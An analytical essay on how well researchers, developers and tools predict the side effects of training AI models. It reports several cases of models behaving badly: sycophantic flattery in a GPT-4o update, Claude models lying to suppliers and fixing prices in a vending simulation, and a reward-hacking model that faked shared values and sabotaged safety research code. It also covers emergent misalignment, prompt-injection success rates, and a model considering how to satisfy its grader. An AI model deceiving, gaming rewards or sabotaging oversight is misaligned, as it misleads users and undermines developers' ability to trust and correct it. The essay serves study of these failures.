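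Ye and colleagues originally planned to count only one of the eight options as correct for each dataset, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. They later found that many datasets changed several behaviours at once, which meant a researcher could name a real side effect and be marked wrong. They fine-tuned the small model on each dataset twice more, tested both new models for all eight behaviours, and accepted any behaviour that both showed, as well as the original target. On average, about four of the eight options were accepted for each dataset, so a random guess would be right 49.6% of the time.

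The broader score is fairer to the researchers, but it also credits them for predicting effects that have little to do with the particular dataset. It counted any behaviour that became more common than in the original model, and Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary fine-tuning data could cause such a rise for some behaviours. In a follow-up release of the collection, they set a higher threshold, based on 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. The narrower score avoids this problem but marks some correct predictions as wrong.

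### How sure the result is

If all 168 predictions were independent, the standard error of the 63% figure would be

√(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 168) = 0.037

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 70%. The predictions were not independent, however. Each person made eight of them, and someone who is good at the task, or who has a favourite answer, affects all eight. To allow for this, multiply the standard error by √(1 + 7ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person. Ye and colleagues do not report ρ, so the table tries three values.

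| Correlation between one person's answers | Interval for any real side effect (chance 49.6%) | Interval for the target only (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% to 70% | 15% to 27% |
| 0.1 | 53% to 72% | 13% to 29% |
| 0.2 | 51% to 74% | 11% to 30% |

Ye and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the datasets, and got intervals about 14 points wide, close to the first row. This method accounts for differences in difficulty between datasets, but not for differences in skill between people. The researchers probably had a little skill. The interval would reach chance at a correlation of about 0.3 for the broader score and about 0.12 for the narrower one.

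They did better on the easier datasets. Their accuracy was 24 points above chance on datasets that all three language models had read correctly, and 5 points above chance on those that all three had misread. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its graph and conclusion support this order.) Accuracy was also 22 points above chance on the one-third of datasets that looked least like real training data, and 7 points above chance on the one-third that looked most like it.

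### Whether the researchers were overconfident

The researchers were more accurate when they said they were more confident, and they described most of their predictions as educated guesses. This counts against the idea that experts feel sure they can predict side effects when they cannot. An overseer who also had some idea of when they were guessing could ask for a trial run or a second opinion on the uncertain cases.

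The study can't show whether the researchers were well calibrated in the strict sense, because they chose verbal labels instead of giving probabilities. The setting may also have made them cautious, since they knew the experiment was about hidden side effects and that the data might be deceptive. An overseer looking at a routine update has no such warning.

After giving their answers, the researchers learned which behaviour each dataset was meant to produce and rated their surprise from 1 to 5. Average surprise rose from 2.7 for the datasets that the language models had found easiest to 3.4 for the hardest. The researchers had barely beaten chance on the hardest group, yet they found it only moderately surprising on average. Hindsight may explain some of this, since by then they had seen answers from the trained model and could look for a connection.

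### What a simple base rate would have achieved

Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the small model more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time would therefore have scored 67% on the broader measure, about the same as the researchers or slightly better. Ye and colleagues suspect that resistance rose so often because the original model tended to answer questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with the questions.

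The researchers can't fairly be blamed for missing this, because nobody had told them the base rate, and Ye and colleagues discovered it only after the study. But an overseer can learn which behaviours tend to change regardless of the data by fine-tuning a model on a few ordinary datasets and measuring the results. Knowing this would have helped more here than several minutes of reading by a specialist, much as a forecast of "no effect" was more accurate than the experts' forecasts about nudges.

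The rule makes the same forecast for every dataset, so it cannot help an overseer choose between two of them. When only the target behaviour counts, it scores 12.5%, the same as guessing.

### How language models did on the same datasets

Ye and colleagues ran the language model GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each dataset at a very high effort setting, and it named a real side effect in 86% of trials. Much of its lead over the researchers came from answering "resisting shutdown". It did not name the target behaviour in 82 of its 192 trials. In 64 of those 82 it answered "resisting shutdown", and 44 of these answers were correct. When the researchers gave a correct answer other than the target behaviour, their answers were spread over seven behaviours.

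The narrower score removes most of this advantage, but the gap is still large, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 57% and the researchers 21%. At a lower effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other versions of GPT-5.6 scored 61%, 45% and 44%. Those three scores would average 50% whatever the models' real ability, because Ye and colleagues chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three of the models read correctly.

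The models did better than chance, though. Three random guessers would all miss the target in (7/8)³, or 67%, of cases, while the three models all missed it in only 20% of cases across the full collection. They probably read these datasets better than the researchers did, even if the exact gap depends on the sample. The models also received each dataset in full, while the researchers looked beyond the first ten examples in only 35% of trials.

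### How far the study applies to overseers

The datasets came from a search for surprising side effects, so their effects should be harder to predict than those of most training data. This difficulty cannot explain the whole result, because the researchers were far from perfect even on the datasets that were easy for all the language models. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and had no practice with feedback. An overseer who spent a day on a dataset, or could train a small model on it first, might do much better.

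In other ways the study made the task easier than an overseer's job. The researchers knew that every dataset had a side effect, and they could choose it from a list of eight. In practice an overseer may have no list and must first decide whether anything will go wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark AlignmentForecastBench.

The effects were often small. A dataset could count as producing a behaviour even if the trained model showed it in only a few of about 80 answers. Some effects were also unstable. When Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from the follow-up release, 66% passed the stricter test for their target behaviour a second time.

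The study used only a very small model and small datasets that machines had written or chosen. It is good evidence that a competent researcher who skims a dataset will often fail to predict what training on it will do, but much weaker evidence about a developer's own staff, who know their training recipe and have the results of earlier runs.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

A second test concerns the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in early 2025 after training GPT-4o on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. The paper describes the failure as a sign of how poorly people understand the way models generalise from training.

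The survey is valuable because people who already know a result tend to find it obvious. But it covers only one result, so it shows that experts missed this side effect, not how often they miss side effects in general or how many false alarms they would raise.

Betley and colleagues, who made the discovery, had not expected it either. They were running extra experiments for a different paper, about whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. They had earlier tried to train a model on insecure code, to see whether it would identify its code as insecure, but OpenAI's automatic screening had rejected the training file. Betley removed the most suspicious-looking examples and tried again. Betley then happened to ask the new model how well aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model had. A colleague suggested checking whether the model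 was really misaligned. It refused a dangerous request, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, one of its answers was clearly misaligned.

The people who built the dataset did not foresee its main side effect and could easily have missed it afterwards. Betley thinks the team was very lucky. The question in its final wording gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing one, and would have to ask about 45 times for a 90% chance. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter screening program might have hidden it altogether.

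In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper came out, Evans (2025), a member of the team, asked whether researchers could predict such behaviour in advance instead of finding it by accident. The talk also described newer experiments, in which the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and also appeared in models that reason step by step before answering. The team had studied the effect closely, but Evans said they had not known beforehand how these reasoning models would behave.

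### Whether it should have been a surprise

Some alignment researchers reply that they expected something like emergent misalignment. For years they had argued that training would generalise in strange ways, and that the only safe prediction was that developers would not get quite what they wanted. They see emergent misalignment as another example of this, and agree that people have very little ability to predict how a trained model will behave.

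Others think this result was foreseeable. In a discussion of *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, an online post about the same research, one reader compared the effect to training a child to punch doctors and finding that the child also kicks cats. Another replied that this is exactly what one would expect of the child. A third explained that text in which someone does all of these bad things, or none of them, is much more common than text with an odd mixture. This is a good explanation, close to the persona account, but it would be stronger evidence of foresight if its supporters had written it down before the experiment.

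Predicting that training will have surprising effects is a different skill from predicting what those effects will be. Many people who worried about misalignment had imagined a model with alien, inscrutable goals. The model trained on insecure code behaved more like a cartoon villain, praising Nazis and talking about enslaving humanity. Someone who expected alien goals would have been right that something would go wrong, but would have tested for the wrong behaviour.

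In their follow-up release, Ye and colleagues found that 96% of the datasets they tested changed at least one behaviour besides the target, with an average of four out of a possible 17. A forecaster who predicts some unintended effect for every dataset will therefore almost always be right, but that prediction does not help a developer decide which dataset to drop.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

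Other critics question the result itself. The best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20% in GPT-4o, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Critics add that a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests scored about 5% on those 48 questions. Evans replies that the two models behave quite differently overall, since the one trained on insecure code still refuses most harmful requests.

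Results from other models are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where the rate of deception rose by 23 percentage points, but only two of their twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Another study of open models, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found rates well under 1%. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* argues that the effect is robust and introduces datasets that produce it more consistently than the original code did.

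The usual way of measuring misalignment may also exaggerate it. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless preferences. For a dataset of aesthetic preferences, a language model acting as judge labelled 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. Another team had found a rate of 4% after training on deliberately bad code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a similar problem with a small model trained on several ordinary datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the standard method counted some kinds of response that were not really misaligned.

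This dispute affects what counts as a good forecast. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment in 7 of 24 runs (29%) on Schreiber and Goldstein's open models. An expert who predicted "probably not" for every run would have been right in most cases, but the same answer would have been wrong about GPT-4o, the most widely used model at the time. Both open models with a consistent effect had more than 200 billion parameters. A forecaster who knew this could have done better than by relying on the overall rate, but nobody knew it until after the models had been trained.

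The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Experts who doubted that training on insecure code would make a model hostile were wrong about the main experiment but roughly right about most small open models. In a fairer test, experts would give probabilities for many models and datasets, and their forecasts would be scored against effects clearly larger than those of harmless training.

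### Predicting which research idea will work

Researchers might be expected to do better at predicting the intended effects of training or another technique. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of ideas from published papers, where both ideas in a pair had the same goal. Forecasters had to say which idea worked better, for example which of two methods more often got a model to ignore its safety training. Only some of the ideas involved training. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the tests in the original paper.

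For the comparison with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment and reasoning. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority view of the five specialists was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 64%, so the specialists may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect.

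Two further figures suggest that the specialists had little skill at predicting the results. On average, a specialist agreed with the majority on 75.1% of the pairs, but five people guessing at random would each agree with it 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best-performing specialist on each topic, and this group scored 60%. But they chose these specialists after seeing the results. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69% right.

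Published ideas make a hard test because each had looked promising enough for somebody to test and write up, so most of the hopeless ones were missing. Specialists may be able to tell a sensible method from a foolish one but not rank two sensible ones. Wen and colleagues also found that people often preferred the more mathematically complex idea in cases where it had failed.

Language models needed special training to do better. Without it, leading models of the time scored about 50% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, even when they could search earlier papers. Their scoring was stricter than the specialists', because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. On the 45 pairs that the specialists judged, the system scored 64.4%, seven more correct answers than the specialists' majority. This suggests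 that the system predicts better than the specialists, but 45 pairs are too few to establish it. The system also got 21 of 33 right in a test on unpublished ideas, each of which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out.

Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, so the descriptions must have contained useful cues that the specialists had not learned to use. The specialists may never have had the chance to learn them, because a researcher sees the results of a few projects a year and reads about others mostly when they succeed, whereas the fine-tuned model learned from thousands of comparisons with the answers attached. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same task with much smaller models. It assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about such comparisons, but the performance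 of Wen and colleagues' specialists does little to support this.

### Choosing experiments instead of predicting them

Researchers who can quickly find out what works do not have to know it in advance. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Each expert then described experiments to the same AI programmer, which ran them and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Language models did the same tasks under the same conditions.

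Jaffe and Sherburn scored models on their efficiency relative to the best expert on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a certain result and a model needed 20, the model scored 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, but on average the model was more efficient than the best human attempt, which is a demanding standard.

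The experts kept an advantage in interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied by chance alone, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment. Both of the experts' habits help people draw the right conclusions from feedback.

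TasteVal gave every participant a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which overseers seldom have for side effects. In a further test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version. Overseers worried about unlisted side effects are in a similar position to those models, because nobody has told them what to measure.

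Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, but only with language models. They took 1,173 experiments and asked each model to forecast the score from the task, a description of the experiment, and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting the last score again gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. The best models' average error was about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211, the error that would remain for someone who knew each experiment's true average result.

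That remaining error comes from chance. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They regard the estimate as a minimum because the AI programmer could also have implemented the same description in different ways. At least a third of the error from using the last score as the forecast was therefore unavoidable, even though the tasks had unusually stable scoring.

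One variant of Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment finished, along with conditions for stopping it early. The variant was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. It also read more widely, so any gain may not have come from the written predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn did not collect such predictions from their human experts, who would have been an unusually well-qualified comparison group.

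## Side effects that developers of released models did not foresee

OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how a change to a released model went wrong. Such surprises should be less common for a company than for the researchers who read Ye and colleagues' datasets, because the company knows far more about its model and can test it before release.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

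In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

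OpenAI's updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not announced it in advance. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal, and 2 points higher on the signals that favour agreeableness. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points lower overall, and training discourages it. Suppose also that the developer plans two changes, each of which would shift the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 if made alone. The flattering answer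 would then still score 0.1 lower. If the developer makes both changes, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, so training encourages it. Someone who tested each change separately would not see this reversal.

OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed. User feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first account, published within days of the update, OpenAI said little beyond admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account relatively thin and compared the second one to a good report on a service outage.

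OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not explicitly told its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers did worry about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

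OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it, but the company's testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because the new reward signal had trained the model to earn the kind of approval the trial measured: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The model should therefore have done well whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were not simply recording whether they liked an answer.

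OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

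Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let personality or deception problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. It also acknowledged that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use will sometimes reveal problems its tests miss. Most of these measures help a company notice a side effect sooner, but they would not have helped anyone predict from the list of planned changes that the combination would make the model sycophantic.

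### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit it. In the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, Anthropic reported discovering that "this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and said it had removed the training for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not give a date for the discovery or estimate how much of the dishonesty the training caused. It attributes the finding to its practice of investigating how different training environments affect alignment.

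The disclosure comes in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation run by the research group Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email, setting prices and keeping the machine stocked. Its score is its final bank balance.

The simulation had already revealed warning signs in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that the model had earned far more than its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes this as the start of a trend that continued in Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. These models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

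An overseer who knew about Opus 4.6 could reasonably have asked whether more business training would make such behaviour worse. In a negotiation, falsely claiming to have a cheaper offer can lower the price. If training rewards a lower price and nobody checks the claim, it will tend to strengthen lying. This is a plausible explanation of what happened, though Anthropic does not give one. The training was probably not the whole cause, unless Opus 4.6 had received similar training.

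After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in the simulation, but less often than earlier models, and showed none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The researchers still had some concern because when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning usually seemed to be about avoiding punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

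Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. At maximum reasoning effort, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference to Opus 4.8 being more susceptible to scammers and negotiating worse deals. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated.

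Removing the training may not explain all of this. The gap shrank from 73% to 27% at a lower effort setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 lost information at maximum effort. It wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at that setting, which filled its working memory and forced it to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. It also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run, and neither problem seems to come from a lack of practice with swindlers.

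Opus 4.8 was also less robust in several tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The safeguards are extra detectors that Anthropic adds to its products.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
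|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Operating a computer | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Anthropic concludes that the safeguards close the gap between the models in practice, but the computer-use results do not support this. That test had only 14 scenarios, so its results are rough. The browsing results make Opus 4.8 look better than it is, because professional attackers developed the attacks used in that test against Opus 4.7.

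The removed training was partly meant to teach resistance to adversaries, so its removal may explain the weaker defences. Anthropic makes that connection for scams in the simulation but not for prompt injection. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 is less suspicious in general. It is less likely to mistake harmless material for an attack, and a less suspicious model will probably miss more real attacks.

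Anthropic reports the loss of business ability but does not say whether it expected it. Andon Labs evidently did not, because it found the scores surprising enough to run the simulation again. It was easy to guess that the model would do worse, since a model with less training in negotiation should negotiate less well. The size of the loss was harder to foresee, and a developer needs to know it to decide whether greater honesty is worth the lost ability.

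Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, twelve days after Opus 4.8. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs judged the new model a step back towards the earlier models. In one negotiation, Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered lower prices. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to start price-fixing. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and that its rate of collusion was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for this. However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

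Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The company says it is the most aligned model so far on Anthropic's automated audit and resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.8. In the vending simulation, however, it invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with other agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anthropic said in May that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. It is unclear which models, if any, received that training, so these results can't show whether it failed. Still, anyone who saw the dishonesty disappear in Opus 4.8 and forecast that it would not return would have been wrong within two weeks.

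### Cheating that spread in a research model

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking. They used real programming tasks from the training of Anthropic's commercial models, but the model was built for the experiment and never released.

Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending the testing program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew the cheating would work. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

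Researchers were surprised that, at about the point in training when a model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When they asked it to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

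This should have surprised people less than Betley and colleagues' insecure-code result nine months earlier. Still, Betley's team had trained a model to imitate written examples, and it was not obvious that a model which discovered its own tricks on ordinary programming tasks would change in the same way. There was also some evidence that it would not, since reward hacking had risen slightly in Opus 4.1 without broader misbehaviour.

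MacDiarmid and colleagues found the problem because they tested the model for many kinds of misbehaviour during training. When they added ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it used tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the safety training had fixed the problem.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on almost every task it could, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also worked for models trained on insecure code. Preventing the cheating altogether and using more varied safety training were effective too.

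The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to sabotage under training tasks much like those used for a commercial product. It can't show how often this happens in released models, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on.

### Changes that turned out as expected

Developers have also made correct predictions, though they rarely describe them at length. When Anthropic removed the business training, it was in effect predicting that the next model would be more honest, and it was right. In Anthropic's own audit, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of honesty, and the rate of overconfidence in a separate test fell to a tenth of its previous level. Anthropic changed other things between the two models, so removing the training may explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic was also predicting the effect of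 fixing a known fault with a suspected cause, which is much easier than predicting from new training data what will go wrong.

The effect of changing the instructions in the reward-hacking experiment was foreseeable for a similar reason. Inoculation prompting had already worked for insecure code, so someone who knew this could have predicted that permission to cheat would reduce misbehaviour in MacDiarmid's model too. But they could not have predicted from the earlier result whether the misbehaviour would fall by 20% or by 90%.

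In a third prediction, Anthropic wrote in May that it expected future models to be even better than Opus 4.8 at telling simulated conversations from real ones. Anthropic uses these simulations to see how a model behaves in situations too unusual or dangerous to wait for, and Opus 4.8 could already recognise them easily. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then asked models to tell real records of use from synthetic copies. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.7, as Anthropic reported in June. The forecast was correct, but Anthropic published it only twelve days before the report with these results, and had probably seen a good deal of the new model by the time it wrote the forecast.

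When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it relied on the safest kind of forecast, that an earlier version of the model would behave as it had before. Hundreds of millions of people had already used that version. In each of these cases the forecaster could rely on a close precedent, an existing trend or a known fault, but nobody had any of these for the combined changes to GPT-4o.

### Why published cases cannot give an error rate

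It is impossible to calculate developers' error rate from two embarrassing updates, one alarming experiment and a few correct predictions. The calculation would require the total number of comparable changes that developers made, including those that caused no trouble, and that number is missing. Companies explain surprises because users complain or because other developers can learn from them, but they have little reason to write about an update that worked as expected.

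OpenAI gives a small part of the missing figure. Between May 2024 and the beginning of May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and the others were fine, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. The other four may have had side effects that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting.

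The missing cases could make developers look better or worse than they are. Suppose two companies each make 100 updates. The first fails to foresee serious side effects in 5 of them, notices all 5, and publishes an account of each. The second fails to foresee serious side effects in 30, but notices and reports only 5. Outsiders would read 5 accounts from each company and could not tell that the second had made six times as many mistakes. Testing, including deployment simulation, also keeps some errors out of the public record, because a developer who catches a side effect before release may fix it without reporting it.

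People tend to quote alarming results and forget ordinary ones. System cards partly remedy this by reporting both. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research that somebody else had apparently begun. Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, a difference the institute thought was probably noise. The next model it tested, Mythos 5, did so 14% of the time.

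The card for Opus 4.8 also records less newsworthy changes. On a test of social bias, the model's accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 81.3% to 72.1%. In about 97% of the errors, it said it could not determine the answer, although the text contained it. Early users complained that the model sometimes told them to go to bed. Anthropic calls this a strange recurring issue, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have listed it in advance as a possible failure.

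Even with a complete set of system cards, outsiders could not judge how well developers foresee side effects, because the cards contain outcomes but hardly any forecasts. For example, they can see that accuracy on the bias test fell by nine points, but not whether Anthropic had expected a fall of ten or a small rise.

### How hindsight changes the warning signs

People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and estimate the chances of several possible outcomes. Those who were told which outcome had occurred rated it more likely than those who were not told, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

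Some testers of the GPT-4o update said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later wrote that, looking back, their impressions "were hinting at something important". It is easy to agree in hindsight, but such comments are a useful warning only if testers make them more often about bad updates than about good ones. OpenAI has not reported how often testers made them about updates that caused no trouble.

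Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 25% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 faulty ones and about 238 sound ones, so about one in seven of the updates that worried them would be faulty. Their unease would still be worth heeding, because it raises the estimated risk from 5% to 14%, but a manager who went ahead would usually be right. If the testers felt uneasy about only 5% of sound updates, almost half of the updates that worried them would be faulty, and releasing one anyway would look much more careless.

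The same caution applies to the business training. At the time, an overseer would have seen Opus 4.6's misconduct among many other odd results from tests and early users, most of which turned out not to matter. It looks like a clear warning now because Anthropic has since connected training in Opus 4.7 with dishonesty.

While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model increasingly speculated about how a grader would score its work. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that this could complicate future training, but that it did not expect significant new behavioural problems in Opus 4.8 as a result. It is not yet clear whether the behaviour will lead to problems in later models. If a later Claude model turns out to prioritise its score over the task, people will point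 to this passage as an obvious warning, but otherwise they will probably forget it.

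## Forecasts by AI models, statistical methods and simulation

Tools might predict side effects of training that a developer's staff cannot foresee. A language model can read the training data, a formula fitted to earlier training runs can estimate the risk, and a simulation can show how the finished model would answer real users. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared all three kinds of forecast with the models' actual behaviour.

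### How AlignmentForecastBench works

AlignmentForecastBench (Chen et al., September 2026) has more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, which range from sycophancy and deception to refusing harmless requests. Covering every combination would have given 8,704 questions, but fine-tuning is expensive, so the researchers trained only some of the models on each dataset.

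Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject. In the finance dataset, for example, an assistant predicts exact prices and returns without expressing doubt. GPT-4o wrote these answers. GPT-5 confirmed that each one contained the failure, then in a second check kept only those that a suspicious safety reviewer would probably let through. Another six datasets contain accurate answers to ordinary questions about subjects such as astronomy and law. The other sixteen come from two public collections of chat data, and most of them show a failure in 10%, 25% or 50% of their examples.

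An outcome counts as positive only if the rise in the failure rate is both statistically significant and larger than the model's drift on harmless data. The second condition matters because, with 200 quiz questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. The rise must exceed this threshold:

threshold = m + K × s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K separately for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold no more than about 5% of the time. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. A dataset then has to raise sycophancy by more than 1 percentage point to count.

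The thresholds are very low for models that hardly drift. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the positive outcomes involve a rise of less than one percentage point. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict an effect that few overseers would care about. When Chen and colleagues removed the smallest effects, the best method's scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

They held back the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the final test. They therefore had to fit any formula using only weaker models and other data, much as a developer has to judge the next model from experience with older ones.

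### Asking a language model for a forecast

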